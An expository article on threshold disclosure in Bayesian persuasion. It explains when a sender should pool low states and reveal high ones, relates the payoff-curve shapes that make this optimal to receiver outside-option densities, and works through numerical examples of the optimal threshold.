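# Threshold disclosure: when a sender should pool the low states and reveal the high ones

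## What is threshold disclosure, and which end of the scale does it hide?

Threshold disclosure is a rule for releasing information about a number, such as a product's quality or a student's mark. The sender, who knows the number, sets a cutoff and reveals the exact number if it falls on one side. If it falls on the other side, the sender gives the same message whatever the number is, so the audience learns only which side it is on. A school that prints the mark of every student who passes but only "fail" for the rest hides differences at the bottom of the scale. An online shop hides differences at the top if it puts the same badge on every product above some quality and publishes individual scores for the others.

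In a wide class of problems where the audience knows the disclosure rule and draws the right conclusions from it, a single cutoff serves the sender at least as well as any more elaborate rule. The curvature of the sender's payoff determines which side of the cutoff to hide.

The question took this form around 2010. Rayo and Segal (2010), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, studied a sender who draws a "prospect" with two features, its profit to her and its relevance to the receiver. She typically gains from partial disclosure, pooling profitable but less relevant prospects with relevant but less profitable ones so that the receiver accepts both. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the general model used in later work. The cutoff is the main result of the first chapter of Kolotilin's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Essays on Strategic Communication*. In the chapter's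 running example, a drug company designs tests for the US regulator. The company does best with tests that report only whether the drug's quality exceeds a cutoff, set so that a good result leaves the regulator just willing to approve. In the second chapter, the receiver has private information, and the best rule can be to reveal every state below a cutoff and pool every state above it. *Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) is a revised version of that chapter and gives conditions under which the sender hides both ends of the scale.

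### The sender, the receiver and a rule fixed in advance

The sender controls information about the state ω, an unknown number scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The receiver will choose an action that matters to both of them. They share a prior F, a probability distribution over states, where F(x) is the probability that the state is at most x.

Before she learns anything about the state, the sender announces a disclosure policy, a rule that sets which message each state produces, possibly with some randomness. The state is then drawn, and the receiver sees the resulting message and acts. He knows the policy and updates by Bayes' rule. He learns the state exactly if only one state produces that message; otherwise he weighs each state that could have produced it by its prior probability and by how often it leads to that message. His expected state after the message is the posterior mean, m. By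 the usual convention, when he is indifferent between two actions, he takes the one the sender prefers.

Much depends on the sender's commitment. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a prosecutor faces a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A fully revealing investigation leads to conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can instead design one that incriminates all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. The incriminating result then occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half the defendants who get it are guilty, so the judge convicts 60 percent of the time even though she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent. This fails if the prosecutor can claim an incriminating result whatever the investigation found, because the judge would then learn nothing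 from his report and would acquit. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting him withhold results doesn't change the possible outcomes, provided that the judge knows which investigation he chose and can verify whatever he does report. Once he has run the investigation that is best for him, he would never want to gather more evidence.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where something outside the model binds the sender: a legal duty to hand over evidence that favours the accused, a grading policy that a school sets for all its students, and a clinical trial that researchers must register before they enrol anyone. These examples are fair, but plenty of advertising and lobbying does not resemble them. For a sender who cannot commit, the model still gives an upper limit on what she could gain by communicating.

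### Payoffs that depend only on the posterior mean

After a message, the receiver has a probability distribution over states. Most results on thresholds assume that the sender's expected payoff depends only on the mean of that distribution, the posterior mean m. The payoff curve V(m) gives her expected payoff at each m.

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) give an example in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*. The receiver can accept or reject a proposal worth ω to him. If he accepts, he gives up an outside option worth r, which only he knows and is independent of the state. After a message with posterior mean m, accepting gains him m − r on average, so he accepts exactly when r ≤ m. The sender wants him to accept. From her side, the probability that he does is G(m), where G is the distribution function of r, so V = G. Two messages with the same mean but different spreads lead to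 the same decision because his gain from accepting is linear in the state.

The shape of V therefore depends on what the sender knows about the receiver's outside option. If the outside option is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then V(m) = m and every policy gives the sender the same expected payoff. If she knows that it equals 0.7, V is a step function that equals 0 below 0.7 and 1 at or above it.

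The assumption also holds when the receiver picks a number a and loses (a − ω)², a case that Kamenica and Gentzkow mention. His best choice is a = m, so a sender who cares only about a cares only about the mean. Curello and Sinander (2022) point out in *The comparative statics of persuasion* that the same approach works if payoffs depend on the expected value of some fixed function of the state, since one can redefine the state as that function's value. The assumption fails for Rayo and Segal's prospects, where the sender's profit varies separately from the relevance that influences the receiver.

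### Which posterior means can a policy produce?

When the sender's payoff V(m) depends only on the posterior mean m, a policy affects that payoff only through the distribution H of posterior means it produces. Under full disclosure, H is the prior. Under no disclosure, H puts all its probability on the prior mean. The sender chooses the policy whose H gives the highest average V(m).

Suppose the state is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the sender reveals it, the posterior mean is 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time. If she sends the same message in both states, the posterior mean is always 0.5. She can also reveal the state partially, by sending "high" always in state 0.8 and a quarter of the time in state 0.2, and "low" otherwise. "High" then has probability 0.625 and mean 0.68, while "low" has probability 0.375 and mean 0.2. The posterior mean averages 0.5 in all three cases. Pooling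 moves probability from the two original points to values between them, and no message can push the mean above 0.8 or below 0.2.

The same holds for any prior. The feasible distributions are exactly the mean-preserving contractions of the prior: those with the same mean but less spread, or equal spread, in the following sense. In Curello and Sinander's definition, H is a mean-preserving contraction of F if

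∫₀ˣ H(s) ds ≤ ∫₀ˣ F(s) ds for every x between 0 and 1, with equality at x = 1.

Equivalently, no convex function has a higher average under H than under F. The two-state case shows why one half of the result holds. For a convex function ψ, ψ(0.5) is at most the average of ψ(0.2) and ψ(0.8), and pooling always replaces several states with their average in this way.

The other half, that each such contraction is produced by some policy, is an old mathematical result. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, credits it to Strassen (1965); Curello and Sinander trace it to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929 and Blackwell in 1951. Kolotilin's intuition is that the sender can garble her information as much as she likes but can never sharpen it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, represent each distribution by the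 integral in the inequality above, which is a convex function of x. A candidate H with the right mean is feasible if its curve never rises above the prior's.

A distribution of posterior means can average to the prior mean and still be impossible for the sender to produce. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability one third, and the sender's payoff is m², where m is the posterior mean. A distribution with half its weight on −1 and half on 1 has mean zero, like the prior, and would give her a payoff of 1. But a posterior mean of 1 requires a message sent only in state 1, and a posterior mean of −1 requires one sent only in state −1, which leaves no message for state 0. The best she can do is reveal everything, for a payoff of 2/3. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this three-state setting to show that a graph of the payoff against the mean gives only an upper bound on what the sender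 can achieve.

The condition assumes that the receiver starts with only the prior. If he already has information about the state, Sorokin shows that his final posterior means must also be at least as spread out as his initial ones. For a prior with positive density, the two bounds together exactly characterize the feasible distributions of final means only if he initially knows which interval of some partition contains the state, and nothing more. For example, an observation that rules out all states above 0.6 makes a posterior mean of 0.65 impossible for that receiver, but this can't always be inferred from the distribution of initial means. A private outside option does not create this problem if it is independent of the state.

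### The policies

Bottom pooling with threshold t gives all states below t one common message and reveals each state above t. The common message has probability F(t), the pooled mass, and it leaves the receiver with the pool mean, E[ω | ω < t]. The resulting distribution of posterior means has a lump at the pool mean, a gap from there up to t, and the unaltered prior above t. If the prior has a density f, the sender's expected payoff is

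F(t) · V(pool mean) + ∫ₜ¹ V(x) f(x) dx.

With a uniform prior and t = 0.6, the receiver gets the common message with probability 0.6 and then expects a state of 0.3 on average. The receiver's posterior mean never falls between 0.3 and 0.6.

Top pooling does the reverse, pooling the states above t and revealing those below. Interval disclosure uses two thresholds. The sender uses one message for all states below the lower threshold and another for all states above the upper one, and reveals the states in between exactly. If the two thresholds coincide inside the scale, no range is revealed exactly and the report is pass/fail. Full disclosure and no disclosure are extreme cases of all these rules; bottom pooling, for example, reveals everything when t = 0 and nothing when t = 1.

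### An example: acceptance at 0.7

Suppose quality is uniform on [0,1] and the receiver accepts if expected quality is at least 0.7. The sender cares only about acceptance.

Under full disclosure, the receiver accepts when quality is 0.7 or more, which has probability 0.3. With no disclosure, he expects quality of 0.5 and never accepts. If the sender instead pools all states above t and reveals the rest, the pool mean is (t + 1)/2, which reaches 0.7 at t = 0.4. The receiver then accepts whenever he gets the common message, which happens with probability 0.6. At t = 0.39, the pool mean drops to 0.695, so he rejects the whole pool and the sender gets nothing.

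No other policy does better. If the receiver accepts with total probability p, the average quality of the accepted cases must be at least 0.7. That average can be no higher than 1 − p/2, the average of the top p of the distribution, so p cannot exceed 0.6.

The receiver would reject half of the accepted cases, those with quality between 0.4 and 0.7, if he knew their true quality. If his gain from accepting is quality minus 0.7, his average gain is zero, the same as with no information, compared with 0.045 under full disclosure. The sender could reveal the low states one by one or give them all a single "low" message, as in Kolotilin's drug tests, since the receiver rejects them either way. The choice matters once she is unsure of his standard, because a few lenient receivers might accept a revealed state of 0.35.

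### Turning the scale round

If we describe the same product by its defect rate (1 minus quality), the pool is at the high end of the scale instead of the low end, even though the situation hasn't changed.

| | State is quality | State is defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver accepts if the expected state is | at least 0.7 | at most 0.3 |
| Pooled states | above 0.4 | below 0.6 |
| Pool mean | 0.7 | 0.3 |
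| Probability of acceptance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Name of the policy | top pooling | bottom pooling |

Reversing the scale reflects the payoff curve from left to right. Each stretch keeps its curvature, but the order of the stretches reverses, so an S-shaped curve, first convex and then concave, becomes inverse S-shaped. Any theorem about top pooling therefore has a corresponding theorem about bottom pooling. Kolotilin and colleagues prove the top-pooling result and leave the bottom-pooling one to a footnote.

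A sender who likes high quality to be visible may still hide the bottom of the scale, so bottom pooling is not always top pooling by a sender who prefers low numbers. Suppose quality is again uniform and the sender again wants acceptance, but half the buyers have an outside option of 0.2 and the other half are choosy, with outside options spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The sender pools all qualities below 0.4, which have a mean of 0.2, and reveals the rest. The first group now always accepts. The choosy buyers accept with probability 0.25, the same as under full disclosure and the most any policy can achieve with them, since their acceptance rate is convex in the posterior mean. Overall acceptance is 0.625, against 0.525 with full disclosure and 0.5 with none.

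Whether the sender prefers high or low states doesn't determine which end of the scale she should hide. Adding a multiple of m to the payoff curve adds the same multiple of the prior mean to her expected payoff under every policy, so her ranking of policies doesn't change. Kolotilin and colleagues use this to treat V as increasing without loss of generality.

Papers order states differently, so pooling the lowest states can hide either end of the quality scale. Kolotilin and colleagues call top pooling "upper censorship" and bottom pooling "lower censorship". *Labels* (2026) also uses "lower-censorship" for pooling a bottom interval of quantiles and certifying everything above it. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) numbers states by how strongly the receiver prefers to refuse, so its "censorship", which pools the lowest states, pools the ones he most wants to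 accept. In its product example, every quality above a cutoff gets the same badge, which is upper censorship in Kolotilin and colleagues' terms.

The meaning of "S-shaped" also varies between papers. Kolotilin and colleagues use it to mean convex first and concave second, Curello and Sinander use it for both orders, and the S-shaped response curve of Feng and colleagues is concave first. When comparing two results, it helps to ask whether the pool contains the states that the receiver would most readily accept if he knew them, because the answer doesn't depend on how an author has numbered the scale.

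## What shape of payoff makes a single threshold optimal?

Whether a sender gains by pooling two states depends on how her payoff curve V bends between them. Suppose the state is ω₁ with probability p and ω₂ otherwise. If she reveals it, her average payoff is pV(ω₁) + (1 − p)V(ω₂). If she pools, the posterior mean is always pω₁ + (1 − p)ω₂, and her payoff is the value of V at that mean. On a graph, the payoff from pooling is the height of the curve at the mean, and the payoff from revealing is the height there of the straight line joining the curve at ω₁ to the curve at ω₂. She therefore prefers to reveal if V is convex between the two states, since the curve then lies below the line, and to pool if V is concave, since the curve then lies above it.

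Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024) use this comparison in *On Monotone Persuasion* to explain why thresholds appear. Kolotilin describes it in terms of the sender's attitude to risk. Disclosure turns the posterior mean into a gamble with a fixed average, and a sender with a convex payoff likes such gambles.

So if V is convex over the whole scale, full disclosure is optimal whatever the prior, and if V is concave, disclosing nothing is optimal. A curve that is concave at the bottom and convex at the top suggests pooling low states and revealing high ones. The two-state comparison does not determine where the pool should stop. The best pool usually extends beyond the inflection point, where the curvature changes. A state just above that point would be pooled mostly with states in the concave stretch, so the curvature around it is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the pool.

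### The theorem

Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper by Kolotilin and colleagues makes the suggestion exact. It assumes that the prior has a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1 and that V is twice continuously differentiable. The version for bottom pooling has two directions:

- If V is inverse S-shaped, then for every such prior some bottom-pooling policy is optimal among all disclosure policies.
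- If V is not inverse S-shaped, then there is a prior for which no bottom-pooling policy is optimal.

The version for top pooling is the same with "S-shaped" in place of "inverse S-shaped".

Let x be the point where an inverse S-shaped V turns from concave to convex. The marginal payoff V′, the slope of V, falls until x and then rises. Since x may be at either end of the scale, a curve that is convex throughout or concave throughout counts as both S-shaped and inverse S-shaped. The threshold may also be at either end, so the optimal policy can be full disclosure or no disclosure. Kolotilin and colleagues add in a 2019 draft that an optimal threshold for bottom pooling lies at x or above. Sun, Schram and Sloof (2022) restate the result for both ends of the scale in *Public Persuasion in Elections* and note that the optimal policy is unique if the curvature is strict.

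The condition depends only on V, so someone who knows the shape of the payoff but not the prior knows the form of the best policy and only has to find the threshold. Earlier results mostly gave sufficient conditions for particular settings, or conditions that involved the prior.

The result also extends to some variants of the problem. Sun and colleagues report that when several senders disclose information at the same time, a sender whose payoff is strictly inverse S-shaped has a bottom-pooling policy among her best responses, whatever pure strategies the others choose. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) studies a single sender with an S-shaped payoff and sets a minimum and a maximum on how informative her policy may be. She still reveals the states below a cutoff as fully as she can, but a stricter minimum makes her reveal more above the cutoff and also raises the cutoff.

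### How a prior can defeat the wrong shape

If V is not inverse S-shaped, it is convex on some interval and concave on a higher one. Suppose the two intervals adjoin. V is S-shaped on their union, and a prior that puts all its probability there can make top pooling, with a threshold strictly inside the range, the only optimal policy, so bottom pooling does strictly worse. The theorem does not allow a prior that gives the rest of the scale no probability, but spreading a tiny amount there changes every payoff too little to reverse the ranking.

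The full proof, which Kolotilin and colleagues credit to Ju Hu, works even if the two stretches are not adjacent. Adapted to bottom pooling, it puts a small probability ε on the concave stretch and the rest on the convex stretch below it. The sender would like to pool the states in the concave stretch and reveal the others, and top pooling lets her do so. A bottom pool that includes those high states must also include every state in the convex stretch, where pooling lowers her payoff. If ε is small enough, this loss exceeds the gain from pooling the high states.

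The difference can be large, as it is for the receiver from the first section who accepts at 0.7. His payoff curve is a step, which smooth S-shaped curves can approximate as closely as one likes. With quality uniform, top pooling achieves acceptance 60 percent of the time. Bottom pooling achieves it at most 30 percent of the time, the same as full disclosure, because the average of a pool that starts at zero never exceeds 0.5.

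If a sender's payoff lacks the required shape, the converse implies only that bottom pooling is suboptimal under some prior. It may still be optimal under the prior she faces.

### Receivers who are easy or hard to please

Such a curve can arise when the receiver has a private outside option r and the sender cares only about acceptance. V is then the distribution function G of r, and V′ is its density g, so V is steep where values of r are common and flatter where they are rare.

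Top pooling is optimal for every prior if and only if g is single-peaked, rising and then falling. A single peak means that most receivers have similar standards. In the extreme case, almost all of them have outside options very close to some value above the prior mean. The sender then chooses the pool so that its mean is just above that value. Shrinking the pool would raise its mean but win hardly any more receivers, and enlarging it until its mean fell below that value would lose more than half of them.

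Bottom pooling is optimal for every prior if and only if g falls and then rises, meaning that many receivers are easy to please, many are hard to please, and few are in between. For example, the density g(r) = 12(r − ½)² is highest at 0 and 1 and zero at ½. The payoff curve, V(m) = ½ + 4(m − ½)³, is concave below ½ and convex above. If the state is uniform, the receiver accepts half the time under either full disclosure or no disclosure. Pooling all states below the inflection point, ½, raises acceptance to 53 percent. The best threshold, 0.75, gives a pool mean of 0.375 and raises acceptance to 55 percent.

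| Outside option | Share of receivers | Accept under full disclosure | Accept if states below 0.75 are pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.375 | 49% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.375 to 0.75 | 7% | 34% | 25% |
| above 0.75 | 44% | 10% | 10% |
| all | 100% | 50% | 55% |

The easy receivers now accept whatever message they get. The hard ones lose nothing, because they still learn the exact state whenever it could affect their decision. Only the receivers in the middle accept less often, and there are few of them.

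The density has to keep rising up to the highest possible state. If it starts falling again before then, V is concave near the top as well as at the bottom, which is the shape Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk study in their model of a polarised society. Polarisation alone therefore does not guarantee bottom pooling, because the stricter group's standards may cluster below the highest state instead of becoming more common right up to it.

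A sender who does not know r could ask receivers to report their outside options and give them different information depending on their reports. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that she gains nothing by doing this here, with two actions and payoffs linear in the state, because a single policy for everybody can achieve whatever tailored information can. The thresholds above are therefore optimal even in this larger class of schemes. The 2016 manuscript of the article also shows that the equivalence can fail if the receiver has more than two actions or his payoff is nonlinear in the state.

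Noise in the receiver's decision can produce the same kind of curve as a hidden outside option. In Feng and colleagues' model, the receiver follows a logit rule. He usually picks the better action, but errs more often when the two actions are closer in value. A parameter β measures his precision. He chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches full rationality as β grows. His response curve is S-shaped in quality, so the sender pools the high states. A perfectly rational receiver would have the same response curve if his private outside option followed a logistic distribution, which has a single-peaked density.

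### A sender who also cares about the receiver

Many senders put some weight on the receiver's welfare. Suppose that acceptance gives the sender 1 + ρ(ω − r), where ω − r is the receiver's gain and ρ is the weight she gives it. At ρ = 0 she cares only about acceptance. A receiver with outside option r accepts if r ≤ m, so her expected payoff at posterior mean m is

V(m) = ∫₀ᵐ [1 + ρ(m − r)] g(r) dr = G(m) + ρ ∫₀ᵐ G(r) dr.

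Differentiating twice gives V′ = g + ρG and then

V″ = g′ + ρg = g · (g′/g + ρ).

The term g′ comes from persuasion and is the same as before, while ρg comes from welfare. When ρ is positive, ρg is positive wherever there are receivers, because information helps receivers choose and a sender who shares their interests wants them to have it.

The manuscript by Kolotilin and colleagues contains a formula that makes the trade-off visible. Write U(r) for the expected gain of a receiver with outside option r under a given policy. The sender's expected payoff is then

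g(0) · E[ω] + ∫₀¹ U(r) · [g′(r) + ρg(r)] dr.

The first term does not depend on the policy. The bracket in the second term is V″(r), so the sender wants receivers to be well informed if their r lies where V is convex and badly informed if it lies where V is concave. Full disclosure maximizes U(r) for every r, and no disclosure minimizes it. Under bottom pooling, receivers with an outside option above the threshold get their full-information value, and those below it generally get less.

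Since g is positive, V″ has the same sign as g′/g + ρ, where g′/g is the density's proportional growth rate. If g is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, then g′/g never rises. So whatever ρ is, V″ changes sign at most once, from positive to negative. V is then S-shaped, and top pooling is optimal. If g is log-convex, g′/g never falls, so V″ can change sign only from negative to positive. V is then inverse S-shaped, and bottom pooling is optimal.

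Both results have converses. If g′/g falls somewhere, some ρ makes g′/g + ρ change from positive to negative there. V then has a convex stretch followed by a concave one, so by the theorem bottom pooling is not optimal for some prior. Bottom pooling is therefore optimal for every prior and every weight if and only if g is log-convex.

This requirement is stronger than "falls and then rises". The density 12(r − ½)² falls and then rises, but g′/g = 2/(r − ½) drops from −4 towards minus infinity as r goes from 0 to ½. V keeps its inverse S-shape for weights ρ between 0 and 4, but at ρ = 8 it is convex below 0.25, concave from 0.25 to 0.5 and convex again above 0.5. At that weight, the sender cares enough about the many receivers with very low outside options to want them informed about very low states. If the state were uniform between 0 and 0.5, she would reveal states below about 0.14 and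 pool the rest, which is top pooling.

The density proportional to 1/(1 + r) is log-convex, since g′/g = −1/(1 + r) rises from −1 to −½. How much the sender reveals then depends on ρ, the weight she puts on the receiver's welfare. If ρ is at most ½, V is concave and she reveals nothing, and if ρ is at least 1, V is convex and she reveals everything. At ρ = 0.75, V is concave below 1/3 and convex above, and with a uniform state she pools everything below about 0.51. A decreasing density can therefore lead to bottom pooling if the sender cares moderately about the receiver.

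Exponential densities, g(r) = ce^(−λr), are both log-concave and log-convex because g′/g is constant at −λ. Both kinds of threshold policy must therefore be optimal, and the only policies that are both top pooling and bottom pooling are full disclosure and no disclosure. Since V″ = (ρ − λ)g, the sender reveals everything if ρ > λ and nothing if ρ < λ. If ρ = λ, V is a straight line and every policy does equally well. The uniform outside option from the first section is the case λ = 0, in which a sender who cares only about acceptance is indifferent and one who puts any positive weight on welfare reveals everything.

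All-or-nothing disclosure, which was optimal in earlier models of advertising and product information, is therefore a special case. For any density that is not exponential, there is some prior and some weight for which an intermediate policy is strictly better than both full disclosure and no disclosure.

Kolotilin and colleagues observe in their 2019 draft that most commonly used densities are log-concave. Someone who picks a familiar bell-shaped distribution for the outside option will therefore get top pooling, whatever the sender's weight on welfare. This result reflects the usual modelling choices as much as it reflects receivers, and it is one reason researchers mostly state their results for top pooling.

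The log-concavity result is older than the general theorem. According to Sun and colleagues, Alonso and Câmara had already shown, for a party leader seeking re-election, that a log-concave density of the voter's type is sufficient for top pooling under some further conditions. The 2017 article by Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues extended the approach to senders who put weight on the receiver's welfare. Later papers cite it for simple sufficient conditions, but its 2016 manuscript already proves results for both top pooling, with log-concave densities, and bottom pooling, with log-convex ones, when the weight ρ is constant. The 2022 paper added a theorem about any smooth payoff curve, whether or not the curve comes from an outside option.

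### The exact condition for one prior

A sender usually faces one prior, and asking for a policy that would be optimal under all of them is then more than she needs. Proposition 3 in Kolotilin's 2018 paper gives the exact condition for interval disclosure under a given prior. Moving the upper threshold to the top of the scale turns it into a condition for bottom pooling. Let t be a threshold strictly between 0 and 1, and let μ = E[ω | ω < t] be the pool mean. Bottom pooling at t is optimal if and only if

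1. V(m) ≤ V(μ) + V′(μ)(m − μ) for every m between 0 and t, with equality at m = t, and
2. V is convex between t and 1.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the tangent to the payoff curve at the pool mean. This tangent must lie on or above the curve throughout the pool and meet it again at the threshold. The next section derives the meeting point from the choice of t, and the section after that proves that the two conditions are sufficient. The two-state comparison shows why the second condition, that V is convex above t, is needed. If V were strictly concave on some short interval above t, the sender could gain by pooling the states in that interval.

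The prior affects whether a threshold is optimal only through μ, the average state below the threshold. In the example with the density 12(r − ½)², the threshold 0.75 is optimal for the uniform prior because the average state below 0.75 is 0.375. It is also optimal for any other prior whose states below 0.75 average 0.375.

An inverse S-shaped curve satisfies both requirements at its best interior threshold, whatever the prior. Other curves can satisfy them too, because V does not have to be concave inside the pool as long as it stays under the line. For no disclosure, the tangent to V at the prior mean must lie on or above V over the whole scale, which also allows convex stretches. Full disclosure has no pool, so V must be convex everywhere, even for a fixed prior.

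Kolotilin illustrates bottom pooling with a marginal payoff V′ that has two peaks, one below the lowest possible state and the other above the highest. Over the whole number line, V is convex, then concave, then convex, then concave. But the posterior mean always stays within the range of possible states, where V′ falls and then rises. V is therefore inverse S-shaped on that range, so the theorem for all priors already applies.

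The condition for a single prior becomes strictly weaker once the lower peak of the marginal payoff moves inside the range. Suppose V″(m) = (m − 0.1)(m − 0.5) on [0, 1], so the marginal payoff peaks at 0.1, falls until 0.5 and then rises. V is convex below 0.1, so it is not inverse S-shaped. With a uniform prior on [0, 1], the sender still does best by pooling all states below about 0.72, which gives a pool mean of about 0.36. The convex piece near zero doesn't affect this result because the tangent at 0.36 lies above it. With a uniform prior on [0, 0.2], however, the sender would reveal states below about 0.05 and pool the rest, which is better than any pool at the bottom.

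By contrast, moving the upper peak inside the range makes V strictly concave just below the highest state. So for any threshold below 1, V is not convex over the states above it. Only a bottom pool that contains every state can still be optimal.

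## Where does the best threshold lie, and what is the contact point?

If the shape of the payoff curve favours pooling the bottom of the scale, the sender has only the threshold t left to choose. Her expected payoff as a function of t is

W(t) = F(t) · V(μ(t)) + ∫ₜ¹ V(x) f(x) dx,

where μ(t) is the pool mean. The best threshold is the one that maximizes W.

### Adding one more state to the pool

Suppose the sender raises the threshold slightly, so that states just above t, with a small total probability ε, join the pool. Those states used to give her V(t) and now give her V(μ), which is a loss if V is increasing.

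The new states also raise the pool mean, because they are better than everything already in the pool. The pool had probability F(t) and average μ, so the mean rises by about ε(t − μ)/F(t). Each unit of increase raises the sender's payoff by V′(μ) whenever she sends the common message, which happens with probability F(t). Multiplying these terms gives a gain of εV′(μ)(t − μ). F(t) cancels because the mean of a larger pool moves less, but the sender benefits from the change more often.

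Raising the threshold by dt adds probability ε = f(t)dt, so the two effects together give

W′(t) = f(t) · [V(μ) + V′(μ)(t − μ) − V(t)].

Kolotilin and colleagues derive the mirror image of this formula for top pooling. The density f(t) only scales the result, since it measures how much probability a small move of the threshold adds. Feng and colleagues describe a policy by its pooled mass instead of its threshold, and the derivative with respect to pooled mass is just the expression in brackets.

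At a best threshold strictly inside the scale, the bracket is zero:

V(t) = V(μ) + V′(μ)(t − μ).

This is the equality in the exact condition for a single prior, which says that the tangent at the pool mean passes through the curve at the threshold. Kolotilin and colleagues state the same equation for the lower pool under interval disclosure. Curello and Sinander use slopes to state the version for top pooling. Applied to a bottom pool, their condition requires the average slope of V between μ and t to equal its slope at μ.

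For a sender who cares only about acceptance, V = G and the condition becomes

G(t) − G(μ) = g(μ)(t − μ).

The best threshold balances two groups of receivers. The left-hand side is the share with outside options between the pool mean and the threshold, who would accept state t if they knew it but reject the pool. The right-hand side measures those with outside options just above the pool mean, whom the sender wins over by raising that mean.

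In Feng and colleagues' model, acceptance falls as the state rises, so both effects change sign, but the equation is the same. Pooling one more state raises acceptance in that state but makes the common message less persuasive.

### The contact point

The tangency condition involves both the payoff curve and the prior, and it helps to separate them. Take a strictly inverse S-shaped curve that turns from concave to convex at x, and choose any t above x. From the point on the curve at t, draw a straight line to the left that touches the concave stretch as a tangent. The place where it touches is the contact point, c(t). It solves

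V(t) = V(c) + V′(c)(t − c).

For a threshold t, the contact point c(t) solves the earlier equation with c(t) in place of the pool mean μ(t). The prior does not appear in this equation, so anyone who knows the payoff curve can find the contact point for every threshold. The first-order condition for the best threshold is then that the pool mean equals the contact point, μ(t) = c(t).

The contact point falls as t rises. The slope of the tangent, V′(c), equals the average slope of the curve between c and t. Starting from c, the slope of the curve first falls below that average, so by the time it reaches t it must have risen above it. If t moves to the right, the curve there climbs above the old tangent line, and only a steeper line can reach it. On a concave stretch, steeper tangents touch further to the left. In symbols,

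c′(t) = [V′(t) − V′(c)] / [V″(c)(t − c)],

which is negative because V″(c) is negative and everything else is positive.

The pool mean μ depends only on the prior and the threshold t. It rises with t because each added state is above the current mean, and its derivative is f(t)(t − μ)/F(t).

For thresholds below x, the whole pool lies in the concave part of the curve, so raising t always helps. When t is just above x, the contact point is just below x, and the pool mean is lower still because it averages all the states below t. As t rises further, the contact point falls and the pool mean rises, so they can meet only once. Until they meet, the tangent at the pool mean passes above the curve at t, and the sender gains by raising the threshold. After that, the tangent passes below the curve there, and she gains by lowering the threshold. W therefore rises to a single peak and then falls.

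Kolotilin and colleagues prove that W has a single peak for every prior if V has a certain shape, and that for any other shape some prior gives W more than one peak. If part of V is straight, an interval of thresholds may be optimal.

With other shapes, a threshold can satisfy the first-order condition without being the best one. In the earlier example with V″(m) = (m − 0.1)(m − 0.5) and a uniform state, the condition has two solutions, at about 0.15 and 0.72. The first is worse than nearby thresholds on either side, and the second is the best threshold.

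### Why the pool extends past the inflection point

Integrating by parts turns the derivative of W into a statement about curvature:

W′(t) = −f(t) ∫ V″(z)(t − z) dz, with the integral running from μ to t.

This can be zero only if V″ is negative somewhere between the pool mean and the threshold and positive somewhere else in that interval. At an interior optimum, the inflection point therefore lies strictly between the two, as Kolotilin and colleagues show for top pooling. The receiver's expectation after the common message is in the concave region, but the pool includes some states from the convex region.

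The weight t − z is largest at the pool mean and shrinks to zero at the threshold. Curvature near the threshold therefore gets little weight, which is why the sender can pool some states in the convex stretch with little loss.

### A worked example

In the earlier example with uniform quality and an outside option with density 12(r − ½)², V(m) = ½ + 4(m − ½)³ and the inflection point is ½.

Write a = t − ½ and b = c − ½ for the distances of the threshold and the contact point from the inflection point, counting points to the left as negative. The contact point solves

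4a³ = 4b³ + 12b²(a − b), which rearranges to (a − b)²(a + 2b) = 0.

The root b = a is the threshold. The other root, b = −a/2, is the contact point. It is half as far from the inflection point as the threshold is, on the opposite side, so c(t) = ¾ − t/2. With a uniform prior, the pool mean is t/2. The contact point equals the pool mean when t = ¾, where both are 3/8.

At 3/8 the curve has height 63/128 and slope 3/16. Its tangent there rises by 9/128 over the next 3/8, so at ¾ it reaches 72/128, or 9/16. This equals V(¾), which confirms the tangency.

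In this example, W′(t) simplifies to t²(3/2 − 2t), so the probability of acceptance is

W(t) = ½ + ½t³(1 − t).

| Threshold | Pool mean | Contact point | W′(t) | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.531 |
| 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.108 | 0.543 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.553 |
| 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.300 | −0.243 | 0.536 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.500 | 0.500 |

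At a threshold of 0.6, the receiver accepts with probability 0.504 if the sender reveals the marginal state and 0.468 if she pools it. Per unit of probability moved into the pool, she loses 0.036 on that state but gains 0.144 from raising the pool mean, because outside options near the current mean of 0.3 are fairly common. She should therefore extend the pool.

At a threshold of 0.9, however, pooling the marginal state loses more than it gains. The state's chance of acceptance falls from 0.756 to just under 0.500. Outside options are rare near the pool mean of 0.45, so raising the mean gains only about 0.014.

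The peak is fairly flat. Missing the best threshold by 0.1 in either direction costs less than one percentage point.

The mirror-image policy, which reveals states below ¼ and pools the rest, lowers acceptance to 0.447, compared with 0.500 under full or no disclosure. No other policy produces lower acceptance, because this is the policy a sender would choose if she wanted the receiver to refuse. Her payoff curve would then be 1 − V, which is S-shaped, so pooling the high states would be optimal.

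### When the best threshold is at an end of the scale

The pool mean and the contact point may never meet. If the contact point for t = 1 is still above the prior mean, then raising the threshold helps all the way up, and the sender does best to reveal nothing. The condition for no disclosure is

V(E[ω]) + V′(E[ω])(1 − E[ω]) ≥ V(1).

The tangent to the curve at the prior mean must lie on or above the curve at the top of the scale. So the first-order condition becomes an inequality at this corner, as it does in Kolotilin and colleagues' version for top pooling.

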